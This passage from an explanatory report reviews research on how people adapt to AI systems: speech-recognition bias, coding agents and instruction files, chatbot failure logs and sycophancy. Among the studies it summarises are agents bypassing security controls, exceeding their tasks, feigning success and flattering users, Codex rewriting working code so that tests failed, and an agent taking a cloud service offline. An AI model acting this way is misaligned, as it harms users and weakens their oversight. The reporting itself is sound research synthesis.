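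The same thing could easily happen with AI, although Tucker and Edmondson's study is not evidence that it does. A nurse who gets a usable photograph by retaking it in a darker corner has no particular reason to report the lighting problem to Google, and the patient's record shows a successful screening.

Unlike a linen cupboard, software can record its own failures. A developer can see how many images the software rejected, even if no nurse complains. But that count doesn't show that the room was too bright or that a patient lost a day's pay. And if people adapt before anything goes wrong, as doctors do when they narrate, there is no failure to record. The researchers in Thailand discovered the causes because their job was to observe people and ask them questions.

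### A script behind the chatbot

*Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a workaround in an office. It is an autoethnography, a study in which a researcher analyses their own experience. Lee, a university staff member, wanted colleagues without technical skills to be able to ask Microsoft's Copilot questions about a staff development fund.

The fund's records would grow to more than 35,000 rows a year for a single faculty, which was more than the model could take in at once. Lee wrote a program to combine and summarise the records in small files that Copilot could handle. Colleagues could then use the chatbot, but the fund's data had to go through Lee's program first.

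According to Lee, the program was easier to deal with than the organisation. Colleagues worried about losing their jobs, and Lee had to reassure them. A manager publicly questioned Lee's job title, and a senior leader demanded that the project cost nothing and go through central approval. Bureaucracy delayed the project for months until a senior academic intervened. People using the finished chatbot would not see any of this work.

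Lee and colleagues describe the result as a paradox. The project was supposed to make staff less dependent on technical experts, but they came to depend on a program one expert had written in private. The program also hid Copilot's limits, since users saw only questions that worked. If Lee left and the program stopped working, the university might discover that it had overestimated what it had bought.

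Some of this work might have been necessary with any software. Companies routinely summarise large tables before showing them to people, and an ordinary database can search 35,000 rows easily. So the program compensated for a fault only if Copilot was supposed to handle the full records. The paper also gives only one side of a workplace quarrel, and the manager might describe his suggestions differently.

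A single case like this can show that something happens and how, but not how common it is. In Thailand, the eye-screening software rejected 8% of images at one site and 39% at another. Someone who had seen only one of these sites might have thought the problem minor or wanted to abandon the software, depending on which one they saw. Studying more sites would make such misjudgements less likely, but estimating what the software itself changed would take a before-and-after comparison, as with the delivery robots.

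### A codebase arranged for an agent

Software teams have rearranged their work the most, because much of it is text they can rewrite. Coding agents are AI systems that read, write and run code with little supervision. They usually start each session with no memory of the last one, so a team has to write down anything it wants the agents to know.

In OpenAI's *Harness engineering* (2026), Ryan Lopopolo describes a team that set out to build a product without writing any code by hand. Starting with three engineers and an empty repository (the store of a project's files and their history), the team had OpenAI's agent Codex write about a million lines in five months. When Codex failed, the engineers tried to work out what was missing from its surroundings, such as a tool, an automatic check or documentation. Floridi would probably call this enveloping.

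The team began with one long instruction file, but important points got lost in it and it soon went out of date. They cut it to about 100 lines that pointed to more detailed documents elsewhere in the repository. They also had to add decisions that people had made in chat messages or just remembered to those documents, because Codex couldn't access them otherwise. The team preferred older, stable technologies that models already handled well, and sometimes had Codex rewrite part of an outside library so that it could inspect all the code.

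For a while, the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up poor code that Codex had produced. They later wrote down their standards and had Codex do much of the cleaning. A count of how much code Codex wrote would not have included those Fridays.

Lopopolo estimated that the project took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. The estimate deserves caution because OpenAI sells Codex, nobody built the same product by hand for comparison, and developers in METR's first study misjudged how much time AI saved them even on tasks of a few hours, whereas this project took five months. The account is more useful as a description of what the team changed. The team had an empty repository, expert engineers and the backing of the company that made the agent, and a team with 20 years of old code might find the same changes far harder.

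### Do instruction files help?

Codex reads an instruction file called AGENTS.md, and Anthropic's Claude Code reads one called CLAUDE.md. More than 60,000 public repositories contain such files, according to *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether the files help. The researchers collected 138 programming tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had written an instruction file. Four agents attempted each task with the developers' file, with an AI-generated file, and with no file.

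Developers' files raised the share of tasks that agents solved by 2.4% on average, and AI-generated files lowered it by 2%. Either change could be due to chance, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files raised the cost of running the agents by 23%, and developers' files by up to 19%.

The agents did respond to the instructions. For example, they used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which probably explains the cost. But descriptions of how the code was organised, which most of the files included, didn't help agents find the right place in the code any sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to write down only special requirements that an agent couldn't find elsewhere. All the tasks were in Python, which models handle well, and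 instructions might matter more in an obscure language.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reached a similar result with 17 tasks from three repositories. The table gives the share of attempts that passed the project's tests.

| What the agent received | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| The whole instruction file | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Documents to consult when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

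The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. Khatri calculated that it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a true difference of 30 percentage points. But Khatri also found that in attempts that had nearly passed, the agents had usually made a programming mistake that no instruction file would have prevented.

One instruction did seem to save time. It was a warning in a project's file that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and its average time fell from about 45 minutes to 34. The comparison involved only five tasks, and Khatri noticed the difference after the main analysis.

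*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found a more general improvement in speed. With an instruction file, the median time to finish a task fell from 99 seconds to 70, and agents produced less text. This conflicts with the extra steps and costs that Gloaguen and colleagues measured. The two studies used different agents and tasks, which may be enough to explain the conflict. An instruction file could save an agent a lot of searching if it answers a question early, but general advice gives the agent more to do.

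Many developers who write long instruction files have probably never run the same task without the file. Like people who promise chatbots a tip, they may not know whether the practice helps.

### When the instructions go out of date

An instruction file can also create new faults if it goes out of date. A team might tell agents to display messages with Python's "print" command, then switch all its code to a logging system and forget to update the file. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of such files had never changed since they were added.

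Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. They asked Claude Code and Codex to add a feature to each project. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code did so even though it pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs. Codex seldom mentioned the conflict, and in 20 of its 80 runs it rewrote working code to match the file. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

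Claude Code clearly could notice the problem, so its failure looks more like giving priority to the wrong information than a lack of ability. Xu and Wu blame the way agents receive information. An agent receives the instruction file as an order and the code as something it has looked up. Developers train models to give orders priority so that malicious text hidden in a web page or a file can't take control of them. This protection is sensible, but it also gives an outdated order priority over the code it once described.

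The researchers then used one sentence in the user's settings to tell agents to follow the existing code when it conflicted with the documentation, and to report the conflict. Agents followed the code in 91.4% of their choices, up from 4.2%. They stopped rewriting old code, and all the tests passed.

In every project, though, the file was wrong and the code was right. Many real teams have new instructions but a lot of old code still to convert. Agents that followed the sentence would then copy the practice that the team is trying to abandon. Users also have to know about this workaround, remember it and perhaps remove it after an update. Xu and Wu suggest that makers of agents could build in the rule themselves, or train models to distinguish instructions, such as "run the tests", from descriptions that they can check against the code.

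### Changes that also help people

Programmers have long told one another to do many of the things that teams do for agents. Clear documentation helps a new colleague, and good tests catch people's mistakes as well as an agent's. Lopopolo points out that a decision buried in an old chat is as invisible to someone who joins three months later as it is to Codex. If working with an agent leads a team to write its decisions down, everyone may benefit.

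There is some evidence that code that is hard for people to understand is also hard for language models to edit. Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, used a measure called CodeHealth, which scores code from 1 to 10 by how easy it should be for people to understand. They asked several models to tidy 5,000 short Python programs without changing what they did, then ran tests to check that the programs still worked. The models were 15% to 30% less likely to break programs with a healthy score.

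The programs came from programming competitions and were at most 120 lines long, so they may not represent the code that companies maintain. Healthy code may also be easier to tidy because it solves easier problems. Two of the researchers work for CodeScene, which sells the measure. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) extends the finding to real projects. In 465 proposed changes written by agents, unhealthy code also took an agent more tokens to review, largely because it tended to come in big files that mixed unrelated things.

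Teams may also choose a programming language to suit AI. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's public code, reported that TypeScript became its most used language in August 2025, and partly credited AI. TypeScript makes programmers declare what kind of data each part of a program handles, so a computer can catch many mistakes before the program runs, which helps people as well as AI. Popular web tools had also started to use TypeScript by default, so its rise doesn't show how many teams chose it to suit AI.

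Borg and colleagues describe a study in which Kotti and colleagues measured how well language models could predict code in 1,008 files written in different languages. Java was easy to predict and Perl was hard. Kotti and colleagues suggested that such scores could show which projects suit AI assistance. However, Borg and colleagues found that predictability was worse than the CodeHealth metric at indicating whether a model would break a Python program, so it is a weak reason to switch languages.

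The interests of people and agents may differ. The overviews that failed to help agents in Gloaguen and colleagues' test might still be useful to a new employee, and a team that deleted them to save money would lose that benefit. Lopopolo writes that Codex's code doesn't always match what human programmers would like, and that his team accepts this if the code is correct, maintainable and clear to future runs of the agent. The CodeHealth review study warns against designing measures of quality specifically to reduce agents' costs. Such measures could stop reflecting what makes code manageable for the people still responsible for it.

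## Diaries, interviews and surveys on who carries the effort

Video recordings and computer logs don't capture all the effort people put into adapting to AI systems. A person may silently rehearse a question, feel stupid when a device mishears it, or decide not to ask. Researchers have to ask people about these experiences, and many have asked those for whom speech recognition works poorly.

### Who gets misheard

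In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recordings of Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so word choice didn't explain it. Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers* reports that the software got at least half the words wrong in over 20% of Black speakers' samples, compared with under 2% of white speakers'.

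Newer speech recognition systems make far fewer errors, but a gap between Black and white speakers remains. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine openly available models on recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group with all nine. With the most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the error rates were 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. With OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 they were 10.2% and 9.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B therefore made fewer errors for Black speakers than Whisper did, despite the wider gap between the two groups.

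Small error rates per word add up over a whole request. If errors were independent, Qwen would get every word of a ten-word command right about 75% of the time for white speakers and 41% for Black speakers. Real errors tend to cluster, so both figures are probably too low, but they suggest how much more often Black speakers might have to repeat themselves.

Speech read aloud is also easier to transcribe than conversation. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) reports error rates between 28.5% and 56.4% when five small or older systems transcribed conversational African American English. All five made more errors when speakers left out a form of "be", as in "she tired". *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) compared transcripts of home healthcare patients talking to nurses. According to the review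 *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, the median error rate with an Amazon system in that study was 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients.

Speech recognition also makes more errors for other groups. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, found average error rates of 15% for white speakers, 20% for African Americans, 21% for members of the Yakama Nation and 23% for Mexican Americans. They had only four speakers per group and tested the systems in 2022. Moving to a larger model doesn't always help. In Ginjala and colleagues' tests on Indian-accented speech, Whisper's medium-sized model had a word error rate of 13.2%, and the larger version had a rate of 19.0%, mainly because it inserted words that nobody had said.

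### Twenty-eight people out of thirty

For *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) asked 30 Black Americans to spend two weeks reporting on their use of voice technology in videos and written answers. Twenty-eight of them (93%) said they changed their speech so that the technology would understand them.

The 93% figure doesn't apply to Black Americans in general, because the researchers screened 1,865 people and chose only those who used voice technology at least a few times a month, had experienced errors, and believed the errors came from the way they spoke. This excluded people who had never had a problem and people who had given up on the technology. On the first day, the researchers asked whether participants had ever changed the way they talked, so the 93% may include some who rarely did. All the participants were Black,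 so the study also can't show how much more Black users adapt than anyone else.

In a newer and larger survey, *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) analysed answers from 215 people, mostly Black, Creole, Caribbean, Hispanic or Native American, in Atlanta, on the Gulf Coast, in Miami Beach and in Tucson. When software failed to recognise their speech, 83% repeated themselves. At the three sites where the questionnaire listed specific changes, 73% spoke louder, 71% slowed down and 60% changed their words.

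In Atlanta, where the questionnaire had a single broader option, 58% said they changed how they spoke or code-switched. This is lower than Mengesha and colleagues' figure, which is consistent with their selection having raised it, though the questions also differed. The 58% isn't a population rate either, because Liang and Wassink recruited regular users of voice technology who considered themselves speakers of underrepresented dialects.

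### Time and attention

Preparing a command can take much longer than the few seconds needed to repeat one. In *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching*, Harrington, Garg and colleagues (2022) studied 30 Black adults aged 50 or over from lower-income neighbourhoods in Chicago and Detroit. For five days, participants wrote down health questions they might ask various sources. They later tried asking a Google Home smart speaker about health.

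All but two participants had trouble waking the device, often because they said "Google" or "Hello Google" instead of "Hey Google". It also cut people off. When one participant mentioned being a borderline diabetic and asked for information on preventing diabetes, the device registered the request only up to "is there any information" and replied with general facts about glucose intolerance. Another participant said they would have to write their questions down before asking them. A third wanted an answer straight away, and said that having to work out how to ask was "defeating my purpose".

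More than half of these people had never used a smart speaker before, so some of their effort went into ordinary learning and might shrink with practice. Harrington and colleagues argue that cultural background explains many of the breakdowns better than age does. Their participants' accounts support this to some extent, but the study had no younger or white participants for comparison.

Practice helps less when the device's timing doesn't suit the speaker. For *Exploring Smart Speaker User Experience for People Who Stammer*, Bleakley, Rough and colleagues (2022) gave Google smart speakers to 11 people who stammer and asked them to keep diaries for three weeks. A stammer can stretch, repeat or block a sound, and the device could treat a block as the end of a request. One participant's "O" in "OK Google" sometimes lasted so long that the device stopped listening. The Mandarin speakers in the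 laboratory study of Google Assistant similarly ran out of time while searching for English words.

Participants planned sentences around difficult sounds, took deep breaths or spoke in a controlled way. One found that a measured pace almost stopped the interruptions, while another found that controlled speech didn't always work. A third planned so carefully for a stammer that they muddled the sentence. Participants also stammered more when they were tired or stressed, or when others were in the room, so the same command could take much more effort on one day than on another.

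These studies show that the extra effort exists, but none of them timed it. They therefore don't measure the effort of a switch, which determined the choice between the two invented speech recognisers.

### Emotion and blame

Mengesha and colleagues asked separately how people felt about errors and about having to change their speech. The table shows how many of the 30 participants reported each feeling.

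| Feeling | About errors | About changing their speech |
|---|---|---|
| Frustrated | 23 | 16 |
| Bothered | 17 | 20 |
| Disappointed | 16 | 12 |
| Angry | 15 | 10 |

Adapting successfully therefore doesn't remove the emotional burden. Someone may resent having to alter their voice even if it works every time, yet each of those requests would count as a success when calculating an error rate.

Five participants (17%) blamed errors on misspeaking or on how they spoke, such as talking too fast, but most blamed the technology. This is a little surprising, since every participant had said before the study that errors came from how they spoke. People can evidently believe that a device fails because of their accent without blaming the accent.

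A person can also hold both ideas uneasily. One of Liang and Wassink's participants in Tucson described always wondering what they were doing wrong, even though "it's really not your fault". Another, in Atlanta, wrote, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language". Many of Harrington and colleagues' participants blamed their own technical skills, and the people who stammer tended to blame their speech.

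Self-blame can help to hide faults, because people who think a problem is theirs to solve have little reason to report it, as with the hospital nurses who fetched sheets from another ward. Smart speakers make this worse when they don't show what they heard. One person who stammers said that if a device answered a question about chips by talking about sheep, they would at least know which word to repeat. Bleakley and colleagues suggest letting users ask a device what went wrong.

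### Giving up one's own way of talking

A Gulf Coast participant told Liang and Wassink that they put on a "white voice" for Siri, Apple's assistant, to get an immediate response. Others described dropping slang or informal contractions, and 27% of the 215 participants said they had imitated the assistant's way of speaking.

People adjust their speech for human listeners too, and one of Harrington and colleagues' participants said of code-switching, "We do it all the time". The laboratory studies found mostly small changes in speed and pitch, but even a small change can matter a lot to the speaker. Those studies mostly had people read sentences from a screen, so they couldn't detect people cutting slang or dialect grammar. An older adult who has spent decades code-switching at work may also dislike having to do it at home.

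A few of Mengesha and colleagues' participants had trouble with names, and one suspected that programmers had included only common, non-ethnic ones. Someone calling a friend can pronounce the friend's name differently for the device, but can't use a different name.

### English for the chatbot

*Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Choi and colleagues in which multilingual people thought of conversational agents as speaking only one language, and avoided languages they didn't expect an agent to handle.

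To see what people do in practice, Bush and colleagues asked 42 students in Curaçao and Aruba to chat with a language model for five minutes about university life and five about local food and culture. Many people on these islands use Dutch, English, Spanish and a Creole called Papiamentu (Papiamento in Aruba), which has perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 speakers and few digital resources.

English was the main language in both conversations. Papiamentu (or Papiamento) and Spanish together made up 15% of messages about university and 24% of those about food and culture. The students' answers didn't support the researchers' prediction that switching languages would feel less comfortable with a chatbot than with a person.

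Some students may have used English to compensate for a model's poor Papiamentu. Others may simply have used the language they study in, since English is one of the main languages of university teaching on the islands. Software also often defaults to a single dominant language, so the heavy use of English doesn't prove that the students were avoiding a weakness in the model.

Whether switching to English improves the answers depends on the question. Bush and colleagues cite tests of GPT-4 and other models of its time in which English prompts worked better than prompts in Bangla, Hindi or Urdu. *Language Matters* (2025) found that models given a general-knowledge test in Swahili scored 48.8% when they reasoned in English and 35.3% when they reasoned in Swahili. For Spanish, the scores were 83.8% and 78.7%. This gain comes from the language the model reasons in, so a developer could get it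 without asking users to switch languages.

Asking in English can also make answers worse. *CulturALL* (2026) tested a model on tasks set in particular cultures. The model was right 36.4% of the time when the prompts were translated into English, about 8 percentage points less than in the original languages. The researchers suggest that translation loses some of the cultural context. If that is right, a student who switches to English to ask about a local dish may get a worse answer, and would find out only by asking again in Papiamentu.

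### Questions that people drop

When the Google Home didn't understand a question, some of Harrington and colleagues' participants dropped it and asked about something entirely different. The researchers don't report how often this happened. The most common questions were about existing illnesses and medication, so the lost answers could have mattered. The device's log would show a failed request followed by a successful one on another subject, but not that the person still wanted the first answer.

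Half of Liang and Wassink's participants (49.8%) said that one way they responded to failure was to stop using the technology. The share ranged from 36% on the Gulf Coast to 80% of the 25 people in Tucson. All participants said they regularly used voice technology, so many had presumably given up on a particular device or task. At the three sites that offered the option, 69% said they had finished a task by hand, and across all four sites, 22% had asked another person to operate the device.

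Most participants who stammer used the same commands throughout the study to avoid ones they expected to stammer on. They remained active users but asked for less, so a company that tracked only customer retention would miss the problem.

All of these studies probably miss the people who gave up on voice technology entirely. Mengesha and colleagues required participants to be regular users, and Liang and Wassink's participants also reported regular use. A study of how many people have stopped using voice technology, and why, would have to recruit from the general population.

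### Supervising AI agents

People who hand whole tasks to AI agents have less trouble making themselves understood, but they may have to watch what the agent does. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where an agent carried out a task in a way its user didn't expect or want. It leaves out cases where the agent couldn't do the task, so many of the failures it covers are closer to misalignment than to a missing ability.

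The researchers identified 23 kinds of failure from 163,487 Reddit posts about agents. In July and August 2026 they surveyed 73 experienced users, over three-quarters of whom worked in software engineering or research. Each person read short scenarios about five of the failures and said whether they had experienced them.

| What the agent did | People who had experienced it |
|---|---|
| Agreed with the user despite the evidence | 15 of 17 |
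| Flattered or apologised too much | 13 of 16 |
| Sounded more certain than it should have | 13 of 17 |
| Kept running without making progress | 11 of 17 |
| Got round a security control | 5 of 17 |
| Appeared to succeed without meeting the real goal | 4 of 17 |
| Exposed private information | 1 of 14 |

The groups are small, and people can report only what they have noticed. Flattery is visible in the reply, but an agent may bypass a security control while nobody is watching. Participants also tended to rate the more serious failures as harder to notice, so the low numbers at the bottom of the table may partly reflect undetected failures.

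Memory is unreliable as well. Before showing anyone a scenario, the researchers asked participants to describe a time when an agent had failed them. Only 36 of the 73 gave a specific example that fitted the definition. Nobody mentioned flattery, though 81% of those who later read about it said they had experienced it. The scenarios may have prompted some people to remember too much, but surveys that rely on unaided memory probably miss many everyday problems. Diaries reduce this problem because people write soon after the event.

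Among people who had experienced a failure, the most common long-term response was to change their instructions, which made up 36% of the measures they described. Others checked the agent's work themselves or restricted what it could do without permission. One participant, whose agent had gone beyond its task, looked through all the changes, discarded them and made the intended fix by hand. They now review every change instead of trusting the agent's summary, but they rated the failure only slightly serious and were fairly willing to delegate again.

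The finished code in such a case shows no sign that the agent overstepped. A manager who looked only at the result might decide that the agent needed less supervision, even though the result was good because of the supervision.

People who had experienced a failure generally rated it as less serious than did people who had only read about it, and were more willing to keep delegating. They may have learned how to deal with it. But the survey recruited frequent users, so it probably missed people who had permanently stopped using agents because of a failure.

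Users can't always do this work, even when they are willing. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 695 publicly reported incidents and concluded that what a person can see, stop or undo depends on how much the agent does between checks. Some incidents harmed people who had never used an agent. For example, Amazon's Kiro agent took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours, and the people who lost access had no part in supervising it.

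### What people get in return

The people in these studies also described benefits. One of Harrington and colleagues' participants liked not having to type or search for the right words. The people who stammer used their smart speakers for music, news and weather, and for one the device had become a main way to play music. Several valued being able to practise difficult sounds without being judged, and most thought smart speakers could help with speech therapy. Harrington and colleagues also cite research in which non-native speakers used voice assistants to practise English.

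For these people, some of the effort is itself the benefit, because choosing to practise a hard "g" is a speech exercise. The effort becomes a burden when they just need a timer and have to say "OK Google" while a pan boils over.

Liang and Wassink found that 63% of their participants would pay for a service that recognised diverse dialects better, and 76% would give recordings of their voices to help improve one. They would be giving money or recordings for accuracy that many speakers of standard English already get at no extra charge.

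Continued use shows that people find a device worth the trouble compared with going without it, but not that they would choose it over one that understood them the first time. One person's convenience also doesn't make up for another's effort. An engineer may save hours by using an agent, even after checking its work, but that doesn't help an older adult who still hasn't had an answer about her medication.

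## Records of conversations with chatbots

People who give up on a question seldom tell anyone, which makes them hard to find for interviews. Chatbot companies already hold records of millions of conversations, many with people who would never keep a diary for a study. These records contain what each person typed and what the chatbot answered, but they rarely show why someone stopped typing.

### Failures that nobody mentions

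WildChat is a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. The users got free access in return for letting researchers publish their conversations without identifying details. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analysed a random sample of 100,000 English conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The analysis excluded sexually explicit conversations, attempts to get round the model's rules, and conversations that consisted only of an immediate refusal.

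There were too many conversations to check by hand, so language models labelled them in two stages. Three models first tagged each conversation with signals from a list of 63, such as a factual error by the chatbot or a correction by the user. Claude Opus 4.6 then used a short summary of the tags, without the conversation itself, to classify whether something had gone wrong. A failure counted as visible if the user reacted to it, for example by complaining, correcting the chatbot or repeating the request. Otherwise it counted as invisible.

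The model detected failures in 62,557 conversations. Of these, 79% had only invisible failures, 12% had only visible ones, and 9% had both.

The most common type of invisible failure was the "walkaway", in which the user leaves without getting what they came for and doesn't say so. In a "silent mismatch", the chatbot gives a plausible answer to a different question from the one the user meant. In a "confidence trap", it confidently states something false and the user accepts it. Rarer types include the "death spiral", in which the chatbot keeps giving much the same answer however often the user corrects it. Only ten conversations had a failure that fitted none of the specific types.

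Walkaways are hard to identify, as Potts and Sudhof acknowledge, because people also stop typing when they have got a good answer. The label therefore depends on the model's judgement of whether the answer was good enough. GPT-5.4 agreed with Claude on 94% of the failure labels when it worked from the same summaries, but on only 86% when both models read the conversations instead. Two models reading the same summary are likely to agree even if the summary is wrong, so the 94% agreement shows that the labels are consistent, but not that they are correct.

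The figure of 79% also reflects how short most of the conversations were. In 63% of the sample, the user wrote a single message and so never had a chance to react to the answer. In longer conversations, 50% of the failures were invisible, so a company that looked only for complaints would still miss many of them.

These labels also miss some adaptation. A user who rewords a request after a bad answer leaves a record of the failure, but once that user has learned to word it that way from the start, the conversation contains no failure, even though the system still has the fault.

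### Old requests, newer models

The models in WildChat are now old, so Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer the requests from 2,000 of the single-message conversations. The newer models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible.

As in the replay of old image prompts, the requests stayed the same, so the improvement came from the models. But the people who wrote the requests never saw the new answers, so they couldn't have reacted to them. The finding that most failures remain invisible therefore follows largely from the study's design. Opus 4.6 also labelled its own answers, and it may have missed mistakes it was prone to make.

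The detailed tags suggest what users may still have to compensate for. Sonnet 4.6 answered without clarifying what the user wanted in 21.7% of cases, down from 39.5% for the original models, and gave more than the user needed in 27.9%, up from 17.2%. The figures for both tags are rough because the labelling models agreed on them only slightly more often than chance. Users can also skim an overlong answer, which a conversation log won't show.

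### Do people get better at using a chatbot?

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) compared newer and longer-standing users in a sample of a million Claude.ai conversations from one week in February. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher.

Some of this gap could arise because the two groups ask for different things. People who had used Claude for longer were more likely to use it for work, for example. When Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, the gap was about 3 points. When it also adjusted for the model, the type of use and the country, the gap was about 4 points.

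People who had used Claude for longer also went back and forth with it more and were less likely to hand it a whole task. They may have learned how to get what they want from it. If so, the success rate partly measures their skill, and new users can expect worse results.

But people who do badly with a chatbot may stop using it. Suppose that half of all new users succeed in 60% of their conversations and the other half in 80%. If three-fifths of the less successful half leave within six months and everyone else stays, the average success rate will rise from 70% to about 74%, although nobody has learned anything. Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't observe people who had left, and that early adopters may have differed from later ones from the start.

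Claude also classified which conversations had succeeded. It may mistake a false answer for a correct one just as the user did, so the success rate probably includes some conversations in which the user believed a false answer.

To separate the effect of learning from the effect of some users leaving, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first day, including those who later leave, and compare each person's early and late attempts at similar tasks. They would also need to compare these people with new users at each date, because the models improve over the same months.

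### The paradox of AI fluency

The time since someone signed up is only a rough guide to their skill. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to measure skill from the conversations themselves. They sampled about 1,000 English conversations a month from a larger version of WildChat, covering May 2023 to July 2025. A language model rated the user's fluency in each one as minimal, low, moderate or high. Refining a request over several messages counted towards fluency, and passively accepting the answer counted against it.

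The researchers found two unusual groups in the data. One consisted of copies of a viral prompt for the image generator Midjourney, and the other seems to have come from someone running a bot in a game's chat group. Removing them left 20,969 conversations.

The most fluent users encountered failures in 64% of their conversations, compared with 24% for the least fluent. The table shows how many of those failures the users reacted to, using rounded figures calculated from the paper's percentages.

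| In every 100 conversations | Minimal fluency | High fluency |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 76 | 36 |
| Visible failures only | 3 | 38 |
| Visible and invisible failures | 1 | 12 |
| Invisible failures only | 21 | 14 |

Fluent users attempted harder tasks, averaging 3.1 on a five-point scale of complexity, compared with 1.5 for the least fluent. They were also more likely to make a partial recovery, which means noticing a problem and fixing some of it. But death spirals were more common among fluent users than overall, so persistence didn't always help.

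Part of this pattern follows from the definitions, because pushing back is a sign of fluency and also makes a failure visible. Someone who asks one question, gets a poor answer and leaves will therefore tend to get a low fluency rating and an invisible failure. Fluency still predicted both success and visible failure when Potts and Sudhof controlled for the length and complexity of the conversation, but this doesn't remove the overlap between the definitions. The ratings also describe conversations, not people, so an expert with a trivial question could easily be rated as minimally fluent.

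Even so, the results suggest that developers who count complaints could wrongly conclude that a chatbot serves its most skilled users worst, when those users are doing more to find and correct its mistakes. Potts and Sudhof want products to encourage everyone to engage in this way. That might reveal more faults, but it would also give more people the job of catching them.

### Wording a question to avoid flattery

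Pushing back is riskier when the chatbot gives in too easily. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 25% of conversations about relationships. Across all subjects, the rate was 18% when people pushed back against Claude and 9% when they didn't.

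Anthropic thinks pressure makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral, particularly when Claude has heard only one side of a story. The comparison doesn't prove this, since people may push back most in disputes where flattery was already likely. But if a user with a mistaken belief objects and Claude gives in, the record will look much like one in which a user caught an error.

Another approach is to keep one's opinion out of the question so that the chatbot can't simply agree with it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users said they asked neutral questions that didn't hint at the answer they hoped for. Others said they told ChatGPT in its settings to challenge their reasoning, skimmed past the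 praise, compared its answers with another chatbot's, or stopped using it for personal matters.

One user used bananas to show how hiding a belief from a chatbot can change its answer. If you ask whether they are an allergen and mention feeling unwell after eating one, the user wrote, ChatGPT will lean towards telling you never to eat them again. If you ask about their benefits and drawbacks, the answer will be more balanced. But the second question also leaves out the symptom, which is evidence for the belief and something a doctor would want to know about. Missing symptoms were one reason that people in the British medical experiment did badly.

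About 8% of the discussion concerned custom prompts or instructions to reduce flattery, while in about 10% people spoke positively about flattery or similar behaviour. Some people said that ChatGPT's reassurance had helped them through a crisis. These percentages don't apply to ChatGPT users in general, because the researchers searched for posts using words related to flattery and then used keywords to estimate how common each theme was.

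*The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) reports further suggestions from the same posts, including using a temporary chat or a fresh account and asking for an evaluation instead of an opinion.

### Does neutral wording work?

Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested the effect of wording directly in *Ask Don't Tell* (2026). They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable matters, including hobbies, relationships and health, and turned each into ten matching statements, ranging from plain assertions to ones beginning "I am convinced". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to all of them, and two language models scored the replies for sycophancy.

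Models showed almost no sycophancy in response to questions, but scored 24 percentage points higher on the researchers' sycophancy scale in response to statements. Replies were more sycophantic when the user sounded more certain. Having a model turn a statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, also found that models were more sycophantic when the user seemed more committed to a view. Across six models, simply telling the model not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Telling it to consider how it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero.

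In Dubois and colleagues' experiment, bare questions were bound to score lower for flattery because they contained no opinion for the model to endorse. The questions also had no clear right answers, so the results show that neutral wording reduces flattery, but not that it makes answers more accurate. Still, for users who want less flattery, asking a neutral question is probably a better method than writing "don't flatter me" in the settings.

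Developers could build the rewording into their products, which would help people who have never suspected a chatbot of flattering them. They would need to be careful, since GPT-4 often changed people's meaning when it rewrote their image prompts. For now, users who know about the problem have to do the rewording themselves. When they succeed, the problem is also harder to detect, because a company that searched their conversations for flattery would find little.

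### After a refusal

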